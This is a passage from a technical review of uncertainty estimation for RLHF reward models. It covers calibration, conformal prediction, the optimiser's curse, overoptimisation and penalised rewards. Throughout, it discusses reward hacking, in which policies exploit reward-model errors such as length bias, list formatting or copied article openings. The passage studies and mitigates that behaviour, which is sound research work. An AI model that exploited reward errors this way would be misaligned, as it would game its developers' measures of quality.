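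No method was best in every setting. The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings but did worse than the small-head ensemble when trained on UltraFeedback. The choice of base model mattered more. The small heads and the Bayesian head, which cannot change the language model's features, did much better on Skywork models than on general ones. On general Qwen 3 models, the adapters and dropout did better. The comparison between base models partly reflects their training data, since the Skywork models had already been trained on about 400 times as many preference pairs as UltraFeedback contains.

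Larger models generally scored higher, but with diminishing returns, which the ETH group attributes to overconfidence in larger models. As size increased, the confident false rate fell more slowly than the confident true rate rose.

### What the multiplier conceals

*RewardUQ* sets β to 2 for the small heads and dropout, and to 0.5 for the Bayesian head. If u were the correct standard deviation of a Gaussian, β = 2 would give intervals with about 95 percent coverage, and β = 0.5 would give only 38 percent. The paper does not derive either value from a target coverage.

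The Bayesian head's low multiplier is surprising because its simplified Hessian makes the standard deviation too small, which would require a larger multiplier. The most likely explanation is that much of the uncertainty in a single score cancels when one compares two answers.

If a posterior's standard deviations were all four times too large, dividing β by four would cancel the error and leave the intervals, and so every metric, unchanged. When β is adjustable, the metrics therefore measure little about the posterior's own scale. They mostly test whether u is larger on the comparisons that the model gets wrong. For example, a suitable β can separate easy pairs from hard ones if u is 1 on the easy pairs and 3 on the hard ones, but not if those values are reversed.

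This also limits what such a test could show about hyperparameter marginalisation, because a slightly larger β would have an effect similar to the modest widening that averaging over the prior precision produces in directions without data.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested how well ensembles of reward models rank examples by uncertainty. They fine-tuned the ensembles on comparisons of machine-written summaries, giving each member a different randomly initialized final layer and a different resample of the data. The average predictions were well calibrated, but using disagreement among members to choose which pairs to label worked no better than choosing at random.

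To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained one model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the true preference probabilities. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from those probabilities, so they could measure the error on every pair. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. They suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Good calibration of the average prediction is therefore weak evidence that an ensemble's disagreement identifies its mistakes.

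### What preference labels leave unknown

Each comparison involves two answers to the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant in the rewards can differ from prompt to prompt. A preference dataset therefore cannot show whether a single answer's reward lies between 2 and 4, and centring the scores only sets the constant by convention.

Most datasets also have one label per pair, which hides each pair's true preference probability. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, use X-rays to illustrate this problem, which applies equally to preferences. Suppose a reward model gives a probability of 0.5 to 1,000 pairs. In one case, labellers are evenly split on every pair. In another, all labellers would agree on each pair, but the model cannot predict which answer they would choose. One label per pair gives about 500 votes each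 way in both cases, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. With two independent labels per pair, the labels differ on about half the pairs in the first case and on none in the second. More training data could improve the model's predictions only in the second case.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets with several labellers per pair. Preferences diverged on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. The main causes were underspecified prompts and differences in taste, such as how long an answer should be, and few of the disagreements looked like simple mistakes. Standard reward models often strongly favoured one answer even when labellers disagreed. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings, predicted an average gap between the two answers of 1.57 points when labellers agreed on a winner and 0.86 when they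 agreed on a tie. When each answer had labellers who strongly preferred it, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for an agreed winner than for an agreed tie.

Aggregating labels also changes what a calibrated prediction means. If each of five independent labellers has a 60 percent chance of preferring an answer, the majority prefers it 68 percent of the time. A model trained on majority votes should predict 0.68, and a model of individual labellers should predict 0.60. A calibration test must use the same kind of label as the intended application.

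Gleave and Irving cite a real case in which labels did not reflect what the developers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries, but the resulting model just copied the opening sentences of each article. They thought that labellers under time pressure had preferred copies because copies were quick to check for accuracy. Finding such a failure requires a different source of judgement, such as slower, more careful labelling.

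### Recalibration on held-out data

One can also adjust a fitted model's probabilities directly, without changing its posterior. For preferences, temperature scaling gives the probability

σ((r_a − r_b) / T)

with T fitted to held-out pairs. If a model reports 0.88 at a gap of 2 but labellers agree only 73 percent of the time, T = 2 corrects the forecast. Isotonic regression, which *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes, fits a non-decreasing step function instead and makes no assumption about the shape of the correction.

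*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that temperature scaling preserves the ranking of the original scores. Best-of-n sampling with the rescaled reward therefore picks the same answer as before. Temperature scaling can correct predictions of how often people will agree with the reward model, but it cannot fix a ranking that puts a bad answer first.

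Temperature scaling and isotonic regression also apply the same correction to every pair with the same score. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, built an artificial dataset with three clusters. The true log-odds were one unit below the model's forecast in one cluster, equal to it in the second and one unit above it in the third. The errors cancelled, so the forecasts looked nearly calibrated overall and a global correction would barely change them. They also found such opposing errors in many of the language models they tested, although some models were wrong in the same direction throughout.

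Recalibration can produce a low calibration error on data similar to the data used to fit it. *WildReward* (2026) fitted a two-parameter version of temperature scaling on half of a reward-model benchmark and reported a calibration error of 2.76 percent on the other half. Both halves come from the same source, so the result is not evidence that the model is calibrated on other prompts or policies.

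### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to choose intervals with a stated coverage. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply it to numerical ratings, which avoid the arbitrary constant in preference rewards:

1. Train a reward model to predict evenly spaced quantiles of the rating. These divide the scale into segments that should be equally likely.
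2. For each answer in a separate calibration set, count how many adjacent segments it takes to include the actual rating, always using the shortest block of that many segments.
3. Sort the counts. With 999 calibration answers and a target of 90 percent coverage, take the 900th.
4. For a new answer, report the shortest block with that many segments.

The coverage guarantee assumes that the new answer and the 999 calibration answers are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new count is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being no larger than the chosen count. The guarantee holds even if the reward model is badly wrong, though its intervals will then be wide.

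The coverage guarantee holds on average over inputs, so 90 percent coverage overall could mean 92 percent on familiar answers and 52 percent on unusual ones, if unusual answers make up 5 percent of the data. Pan and colleagues also prove approximate coverage for individual inputs, but the proof assumes a large calibration set and accurate quantile estimates. They acknowledge that severe distribution shift during policy optimisation could make the intervals unreliable.

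Their main experiment ranks test answers by uncertainty and measures prediction error on the most certain half. On HelpSteer, the mean squared error was 0.611 for a random half of the answers, 0.433 with a deep ensemble and 0.387 with their method. Like the ranking score, this measures accuracy and the ordering of uncertainties, and gives little information about coverage.

Conformal prediction is much less informative for binary preferences. If people prefer the first answer 60 percent of the time, only the set containing both answers covers the next label with 90 percent probability. An interval for the 60 percent itself would be more useful, but Barber (2020) proves in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that such an interval cannot be narrow without further assumptions. If the true probability is 0.5 everywhere and no input repeats, any method that guarantees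 90 percent coverage for all distributions must produce intervals with an average length of at least 0.9, no matter how much data it uses.

*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gets further by assuming the Bradley–Terry model. The method constructs a conformal set of labels with a miss rate of at most γ, then keeps every reward gap that would give this set a probability of at least 1 − γ/α. The set of gaps misses the true one with probability at most α. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, there are three possible results: people prefer the first answer at least 80 percent of the time, they prefer it at most 20 percent of the time, or any gap is possible. The third result will be common when labels are noisy.

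If the Bradley–Terry assumption is wrong, the bound on the miss rate becomes

α(1 + Δ/γ)

where Δ is the average difference between the true and assumed preference probabilities. In the example, a Δ of only 0.02 doubles the bound from 10 to 20 percent. The actual miss rate may be lower.

### Recalibration compared with marginalisation

| Method | What it provides | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter marginalisation | Correct posterior probabilities, on average over the prior | The prior and likelihood are right |
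| Temperature scaling | The best single rescaling for the held-out data, with no exact guarantee | New pairs resemble the held-out pairs |
| Conformal intervals for ratings | At least the stated coverage, on average over inputs | New answers are exchangeable with the calibration answers |
| Conformal sets for reward gaps | At least the stated coverage, on average over pairs | Exchangeability and the Bradley–Terry model |

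Marginalising over hyperparameters gives a posterior that remains correct for an answer selected by an optimiser, if the prior and likelihood are right and the optimiser saw only the training data and the reward model. The optimiser's choice then adds no information about the true reward. Marginalisation can also widen the error bars in some directions and leave others unchanged, which a single temperature cannot do.

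Unlike averaging over hyperparameters, recalibration can correct an average error that comes from a wrong model, but only on inputs like those in the held-out set. Neither method's guarantee applies as it stands, because training a policy against the reward changes the inputs, and the reward model is almost certainly wrong in some respect. Combining the methods may still help, for instance by averaging over hyperparameters first and then recalibrating on fresh labels for the policy's own answers. Those labels would need updating as the policy changed.

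*RewardUQ* left out policy optimisation to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the complications of reinforcement learning. Its calibration results therefore apply to RewardBench pairs, which were not selected by an optimiser for their high scores.

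## Optimising a policy against an uncertain reward model

Developers generate many answers and keep or reinforce the ones that the reward model scores highest. These are disproportionately answers that it overrates.

### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when a decision analyst picks the option with the highest estimated value, that option turns out worse than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options and independent Gaussian errors, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations, and with ten options by 1.54. The effect is smaller if some options are clearly better than others, or if the errors are positively correlated, since an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't change the choice.

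Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof:

1. The chosen option's true value is at most that of the truly best option. The chosen estimate therefore exceeds its own true value by at least as much as it exceeds the best option's true value.
2. The chosen estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate. The excess is therefore at least the error in the best option's estimate.
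3. That error averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased. The average disappointment therefore cannot be negative.

Smith and Winkler propose ranking the options by their posterior means. Choosing the highest-ranked option adds no information beyond the estimates, so an exactly correct posterior remains correct for that option. On average, the chosen option's true value equals its posterior mean, however many options there were.

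The guarantee fails if the assumed prior is wrong, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out. A hierarchical analysis offers some protection by treating the prior's own parameters, the hyperparameters, as unknown and learning them from the data. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used such an analysis.

### Choosing the best of 100 candidates

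Suppose a policy generates 100 answers whose true values are standard normal, and a reward model scores each with an independent standard normal error. The scores have variance 2. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the top score averages 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. Half of the variance in the scores comes from true value, so the correct posterior mean of an answer's true value is half its score. The true value of the top-scoring answer therefore averages 1.77.

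Now suppose the analyst assumes a prior variance of 4. The posterior mean becomes 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 times the score, and the prediction for the winner is 2.84, which is too high by more than 1.

This mistake is detectable from the 100 scores, because their variance would be about 5 if the prior variance were 4. ML-II sets the prior variance to the mean squared score minus the known error variance of 1. This estimate is typically between 0.7 and 1.3, and the prediction for the winner averages 1.76.

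| Prediction for the winner | Average |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 3.55 |
| Posterior mean, prior variance fixed at 4 | 2.84 |
| Posterior mean, prior variance set by ML-II | 1.76 |
| Posterior mean, averaged over the prior variance | 1.76 |
| Actual true value | 1.77 |

The fourth row uses a flat prior on the logarithm of the scores' total variance. Averaging over the hyperparameter leaves the central prediction unchanged and raises the winner's standard deviation from 0.71 to about 0.75. The 100 scores determine the hyperparameter well, so nearly all the benefit comes from estimating it, and averaging over it adds little.

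An ordinary calibration check would miss the bad prior. With the prior variance fixed at 4, the 95 percent intervals contain the true value for 97 percent of all candidates, so they look slightly cautious. But they contain it for only about 83 percent of the winners.

The example simplifies the problem by assuming that the analyst knows the error variance. If both variances are unknown, the scores determine only their sum, and a total of 2 could mean any mixture of true value and error. Averaging then matters much more. If every split is equally likely beforehand, the standard deviation of the winner's true value rises from 0.71 to about 1.18. But the central prediction depends entirely on the prior over splits, and only outside evidence, such as careful human ratings of some of the answers, can determine the split.

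### An error that every hypothesis shares

Suppose labellers give credit for length. Let L be an answer's length relative to the ideal, in standard deviations, and let the labelled reward be v + L, where v is the quality of the content. The reward model adds its usual error. The scores now have variance 3, and the top score among 100 answers averages 4.34.

ML-II correctly estimates the variance of the quantity behind the labels as 2 and predicts 2.90 for the winner. This is exactly right as a prediction of what labellers would reward, but only half of it, 1.45, comes from content, and the rest comes from length. Averaging over the prior variance gives almost the same answer, because length counts as value under every hypothesis in the posterior.

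If departures from the ideal length also make answers worse, selection can become harmful. Suppose true quality is v − L²/2:

| Candidates | Average top score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 100 | 4.34 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 6.67 | −0.60 |

This is overoptimisation. The optimiser's curse alone does not make true quality fall. In the first example, where the errors are independent noise, the winner's true value keeps rising with more candidates even though its score is always too high.

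*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example of a related failure in choosing treatments. The model in the example is accurate and calibrated on average, the historical data come from random assignment, and fitting and evaluation use separate samples. Yet the treatment that looks best has a realised benefit of zero, because the model is wrong in a region with little data and the optimiser selects from that region.

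### Overoptimisation and ensembles

Most experiments on overoptimisation use the same design as the Laplace-LoRA test, with a large gold model in place of human judges and a smaller proxy trained on its labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion. They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the original. The change in gold score closely followed

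- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more training data delayed the fall.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several proxy reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum (worst-case optimisation), and the mean minus a multiple of the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimisation, or UWO). In some experiments they also flipped 25 percent of the labels to make the task more realistic. The two conservative rules, worst-case optimisation and UWO, almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling and improved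 the final gold score by up to 70 percent. In reinforcement learning they reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds beat a single reward model, but neither eliminated reward hacking, because the members often made the same mistakes. For example, policies trained to be helpful wrote too many answers as lists, and every member of the ensemble rewarded this. Gleave and Irving had also suspected that a shared pretrained model made their ensemble members too similar.

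The 100-candidate example shows how much a shared error can matter. Suppose each of five members has an error variance of 1, of which 0.8 is common to all five. Their average then has an error variance of 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84. An analyst sees only the disagreement between members, which has variance 0.2, and by assuming independent errors calculates an error variance of 0.2/5 = 0.04 for the average. The top average score is about 3.40, and the analyst, using ML-II to estimate the prior variance, predicts a true value of 3.33 for the winner. The winner's true value is 1.85 on average. Adding more members would hardly help, because the shared 0.8 would remain.

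### A single reward that accounts for uncertainty

Policy training usually maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is the policy before training, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. (This β has no connection with the interval multiplier in *RewardUQ*.) If the reward is known, the best policy is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask what single number should replace r when the reward model supplies a distribution over rewards. Their first derivation treats policy training as Bayesian inference:

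1. Call an answer with reward r "optimal" with probability exp(r/β), after shifting the rewards so that the highest possible one is zero.
2. If r is uncertain, average this probability over r, which gives E[exp(r/β)].
3. Apply Bayes' rule with π_ref as the prior over answers. The resulting policy is proportional to π_ref(y | x) E[exp(r/β)].
4. Match this to the formula for a known reward. The effective reward is β log E[exp(r/β)].

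Because the exponential function is convex, this effective reward is at least the mean μ, and uncertainty raises it. If r is equally likely to be 1 or 3 and β = 1, the effective reward is 2.43, although the mean is 2. A policy trained this way would favour answers whose reward is uncertain.

This optimism comes from averaging inside the exponential and is not a general consequence of Bayesian averaging. Averaging the original training objective over r instead replaces r with μ, because the objective is linear in the reward. The effective reward is then 2, with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty. This agrees with Smith and Winkler's result that a correct posterior mean needs no further correction after selection. A penalty for uncertainty therefore needs a separate justification, such as risk aversion or doubt about the posterior.

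Hahami and colleagues' second derivation supplies one. An adversary replaces the believed reward distribution p with a worse one, Q, but pays for the change:

min over Q of E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p)

Let Q* be proportional to p(r) exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low rewards. The quantity to be minimised can be rewritten as

β KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log E[exp(−r/β)]

with the expectation taken over p. The first term is zero when Q = Q* and positive otherwise, so the minimum is −β log E[exp(−r/β)]. In the example, this gives 1.57. The two results have the common form

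±β log E[exp(±r/β)]

with plus signs for the optimistic version and minus signs for the pessimistic one. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², E[exp(tr)] = exp(μt + σ²t²/2). Setting t to 1/β or −1/β gives

μ + σ²/(2β) or μ − σ²/(2β)

The pessimistic formula includes Coste and colleagues' three rules as special cases. It approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks towards zero, and for a Gaussian it is UWO with a multiplier of 1/(2β). The Gaussian version can be very inaccurate for other distributions when β is small. With β = 0.1 in the two-point example, the exact pessimistic reward is 1.07, while the Gaussian formula gives −3, far below either possible reward.

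### Why the scale of the uncertainty matters

A developer who tunes the multiplier in UWO can compensate for a variance that is uniformly too large or too small. The formula μ − σ²/(2β) removes this freedom, so the variance has to be right. Suppose β = 0.25, which makes the multiplier 2:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| True standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Effective reward | 2.50 | 2.42 |
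| Effective reward if both standard deviations are doubled | 1.00 | 2.18 |

Doubling every standard deviation quadruples every penalty, which reverses the ranking. Errors this large are realistic. For example, the simplified Hessian in *RewardUQ* can make a variance four to about 80 times too small.

Even a perfectly specified ensemble estimates the variance poorly when it has few members. For K independent draws from a Gaussian, the relative standard error of the sample variance is √(2/(K − 1)), which is about 71 percent for five members. If the true variance is 1, the middle 95 percent of five-member estimates runs from 0.12 to 2.79. With β = 0.1, the penalty should be 5, but it would range from 0.6 to 14. Reducing the relative error to 10 percent would take 201 members. By comparison, averaging over a prior precision informed by only five well-determined weights would raise the variance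 in unconstrained directions by 22 percent under the Gaussian approximation.

Selection makes this worse, because an optimiser that maximises the mean minus a penalty favours answers whose variance the ensemble happens to underestimate, just as it favours answers whose mean is too high. The penalised score is therefore also subject to the optimiser's curse. Replacing the Gaussian formula with the exact one computed from the members' scores does not avoid the problem. Hahami and colleagues note that the exact formula's estimate is too high on average in small ensembles and sensitive to single low scores, and they recommend the Gaussian version as the default.

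The multiplier 1/(2β) also assumes the same β for the policy's KL penalty and the adversary's cost. Hahami and colleagues make this assumption but say that the two coefficients play different roles and need not be equal. If the adversary's cost is cβ, the multiplier becomes 1/(2cβ), and c must also be chosen. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the formula on a trained policy.

### Penalties based on variance estimates

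Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward unchanged and multiply the KL penalty for each answer by the variance of its reward, so the policy can move more freely towards answers with reliable scores than towards those with uncertain ones. In a simulation with three possible answers, where the worst one had the noisiest score, ordinary optimisation did worse than random choice 39 percent of the time, compared with 0.15 percent for the variance-aware version.

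Their theory assumes that the errors are Gaussian with mean zero and independent across answers. If a reward model gives credit for length, the errors are not independent, because the scores of all long answers rise together. In some of their language-model experiments, the errors have mean zero by construction, because a prompted model gives an interval for each score and they define the "true" reward as its midpoint.

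Banerjee and colleagues also trained a small language model, GPT-2, against an ensemble of ten reward models, which often disagreed although they shared the same data and hyperparameters. They trained 80 policies with each method, and true rewards varied less among the variance-aware policies. This is weak evidence of better optimisation, because a stronger penalty also keeps policies closer to where they started, and policies that never changed would show hardly any variation.

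Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, allow for differences between annotators. In their model, an annotator with characteristics c prefers answer a to answer b with probability

σ(s(c) · (r_a − r_b))

where s(c) measures reliability. At s = 2 the annotator follows the reward more consistently than the Bradley–Terry model predicts, at s = 0 the choice is random, and at negative values the annotator tends to pick the worse answer. Liu and colleagues fitted s and a linear reward together, using 42,306 comparisons from a dataset with 1,500 annotators and fixed features from a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Uncertainty about reliability widens the confidence interval for the reward, and their selection rule picks the answer with the highest lower bound.

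They tested the rule on 805 prompts, with another reward model as the gold standard. The lower bound gave a higher gold score in 17 of 20 comparisons, which covered four selection rules and five numbers of candidates. The results for plain best-of-n sampling were:

| Candidates | Highest estimated reward | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
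| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The penalty improved every row by between 1.7 and 5.7 points. But scores in both columns fall by about 50 points between 40 and 128 candidates, so it did almost nothing to prevent the decline. This would be expected if the model does not account for most of the harmful error. The interval covers sampling error in a linear reward on fixed features, and it assumes that annotators differ in how reliably they judge a common reward. It does not allow for annotators who want different things, or for a shared preference that developers would reject. The Laplace-LoRA penalties did reduce overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, though with a different proxy and gold model.

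### Worst-case reward heads

Other methods look for the worst plausible reward model without averaging over a posterior. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, keep the embeddings fixed and let an adversary change the weights φ of the linear reward head. Their method, AdvPO, allows every φ that satisfies

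(φ − φ̂)ᵀ M (φ − φ̂) ≤ b²

Here φ̂ is the fitted head, b sets the size of the region, and M sums the outer products of the training embeddings and adds λI. The adversary can therefore change φ most in directions that the training data barely cover. Let g be the policy's average embedding minus the average embedding of a set of reference answers. The policy's worst-case advantage over the reference answers is

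φ̂ᵀg − b √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

AdvPO's penalty applies to the policy's average shift, so it can be much smaller than a separate penalty on each answer. Suppose two answers lie one unit from the reference in opposite directions, with M = I and b = 1. Separate penalties would average 1, but AdvPO's penalty is zero because any change in φ that lowers one answer's reward raises the other's by the same amount. A zero penalty is correct if the only unseen error is in the linear head. The penalty does not protect against errors in the embeddings, and the theorem behind the region assumes an infinitely wide network.

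Evaluations by people and GPT-4 favoured AdvPO over ordinary training. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise, AdvPO won 75 percent of comparisons and lost 18 percent. On Anthropic's dialogue data, it won 31 percent and lost 20 percent. Much of the gain on TL;DR came from the reference answers AdvPO uses. When ordinary training used them too, AdvPO won 55 percent and lost 39 percent.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, focus instead on the advantage. Many training methods sample a group of answers to each prompt and calculate each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group average. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error that flips the sign trains the policy in the wrong direction.

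For a linear head, answer j's advantage A_j is the head's weights multiplied by the difference between the answer's features h_j and the group's average features h̄. If the adversary moves the weights by a distance of at most ε, the advantage changes by at most ε‖h_j − h̄‖. The smallest move that can flip its sign is therefore

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

Ono and colleagues multiply each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j. With ε = 0.15, an answer with an advantage of 0.6 and a feature distance of 2 has Δ_j = 0.6/2 = 0.3 and a weight of 0.5. If the feature distance is 6, Δ_j falls to 0.6/6 = 0.1 and the weight becomes −0.5, which reverses the update. They set ε to a chosen quantile of the Δ_j values in each batch, so rescaling every Δ_j leaves the weights unchanged, and the method needs no calibrated variance. But for a given quantile, it reverses the same share of updates however accurate the reward model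 is.

The method, SignCert-PO, assumes that the head could be wrong by the same amount in every direction. It doesn't use the training data to decide which directions are uncertain, so it is convenient for reward models whose data are private. The adversary changes only the head, not the features. But when Ono and colleagues perturbed the whole reward model, answers with a large Δ still kept their signs more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72. These answers also agreed with the gold model more often.

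The figures compare several methods by the percentage of cases in which a gold model preferred the policy's answer to a human-written one. The base models were Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. BSPO, another published method, changes how the reward model is trained.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
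|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| No protection except a KL penalty | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| UWO, three reward models | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

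The ensemble penalty did worse than no protection in all four TL;DR columns and better in both AlpacaFarm columns. On AlpacaFarm, unprotected training left the policy worse than it had been at the start, and the penalty helped mostly by preventing that loss. The ensemble's members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size similar, which put UWO at a disadvantage. With Pythia 1B on TL;DR, however, larger members did not help.

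SignCert-PO was best in five of the six columns, but BSPO clearly beat it in the other. Several entries, including most of those for UWO and BSPO, come from a single training run. Ono and colleagues also chose each method's settings by the gold win rate, which a developer would not have in practice. SignCert-PO helped most when the reward model had little training data. It did not replace the KL penalty, because with β = 0.001 the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

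### Unfamiliar features

A further option is to penalise answers that look unusual to the reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features from the prompt and answer, using ordinary outputs from the policy. Its error tends to be larger on unfamiliar answers. The selection score is

r − λ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

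Yu and colleagues assume that the reward model's harmful errors occur on answers atypical of the policy. The prediction error is not a variance and has no natural scale, so they standardise both terms before combining them.

They sampled up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter language model and checked whether the selected answer was correct. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. "Peak" is the best accuracy at any number of samples, and "final" is the accuracy at 512.

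| Selection by | GSM8K peak | GSM8K final | MATH-500 peak | MATH-500 final | BigBench-Hard peak | BigBench-Hard final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline, and combining it with the reward worked best. On the other two datasets, the penalty alone worked better than the combination. The reward was so misleading on BigBench-Hard that selecting by it cut accuracy to 1.7 percent, which no modest correction for uncertainty could have prevented.

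Some of the penalty's benefit may come from detecting formatting errors. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, incorrect answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer didn't use the required format for the final result, which probably made it look unfamiliar. The penalty would not catch a flaw that is already common in the policy's ordinary outputs, because the predictor would have learned to predict it.

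The larger networks predicted the features with about half the error of the smaller ones but led to lower final accuracy on GSM8K, at 78.4 to 80.2 percent against 81.3 to 82.2. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger networks also predicting the features of unfamiliar answers well, which removed the signal that an answer was unfamiliar. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network also worked poorly, with a final accuracy of at most 74.9 percent.

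## Value models and process reward models

Unlike a reward model, a value model often has training targets that change during training. Observed returns are slow to collect and noisy, so many reinforcement learning algorithms build the target partly from the model's own predictions. This changes what a posterior over the model's weights means.

### Training on the model's own estimates

The usual value model is a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and then following the policy, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k. The discount γ is a little below 1. After a transition from s to s′ with reward r, temporal-difference (TD) learning moves Q(s, a) towards the target

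r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the policy's action in s′. Using an estimate inside a target in this way is known as bootstrapping.

Suppose state A always leads to state B with no reward, and γ = 0.9. If B is worth 1 but the model estimates 3, the target for A is 2.7, although A is worth only 0.9. More data on the step from A to B will not correct this error.

Choosing actions adds an upward bias through the optimiser's curse. If B offers two equally good actions whose estimates have independent standard normal errors, the higher estimate is too high by 0.56 on average. If every state is like this and fresh errors appear at each step, the average overestimate b settles at about 5, the solution of b = 0.9(b + 0.56). An agent that is still acting in its environment corrects such overestimates much as Bayesian optimisation does. Offline reinforcement learning has no such correction because the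 agent has only a fixed dataset.

In *Bayesian Bellman Operators*, Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021) point out that each target r + γQ(s′, a′) is a noisy measurement of the Bellman operator applied to the current estimate Q, which is the average of such targets. Earlier Bayesian work treated the targets as noisy measurements of the true value, but they change when the weights of Q change.

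The marginal likelihood then no longer has its usual meaning. Suppose every estimate is too high by e. Every target is then too high by γe, so the gap between estimate and target is only (1 − γ)e. With γ = 0.99, an error of 10 everywhere produces a gap of 0.1. A marginal likelihood computed from such gaps mostly measures whether a model's predictions agree with one another. Both ML-II and hyperparameter marginalisation would rely on this marginal likelihood.

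Fellows and colleagues separate the two roles of the network:

1. Fix the weights ω of a Q-function. The targets are now draws from a fixed distribution.
2. Infer a posterior over the parameters φ of a second model, which predicts those targets.
3. Average the second model's predictions over φ.
4. Adjust ω until the Q-function equals that average.

For a fixed ω, there is again a marginal likelihood, but it measures how well the model predicts one-step targets, not returns. Fellows and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on the true Bellman operator if the model class contains it, and otherwise on the closest approximation, as a misspecified regression posterior typically does. Their algorithm solved continuous control tasks on which soft actor-critic, a standard method, failed, which is evidence that it explores well but not that it is calibrated.

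### Shared and independent targets

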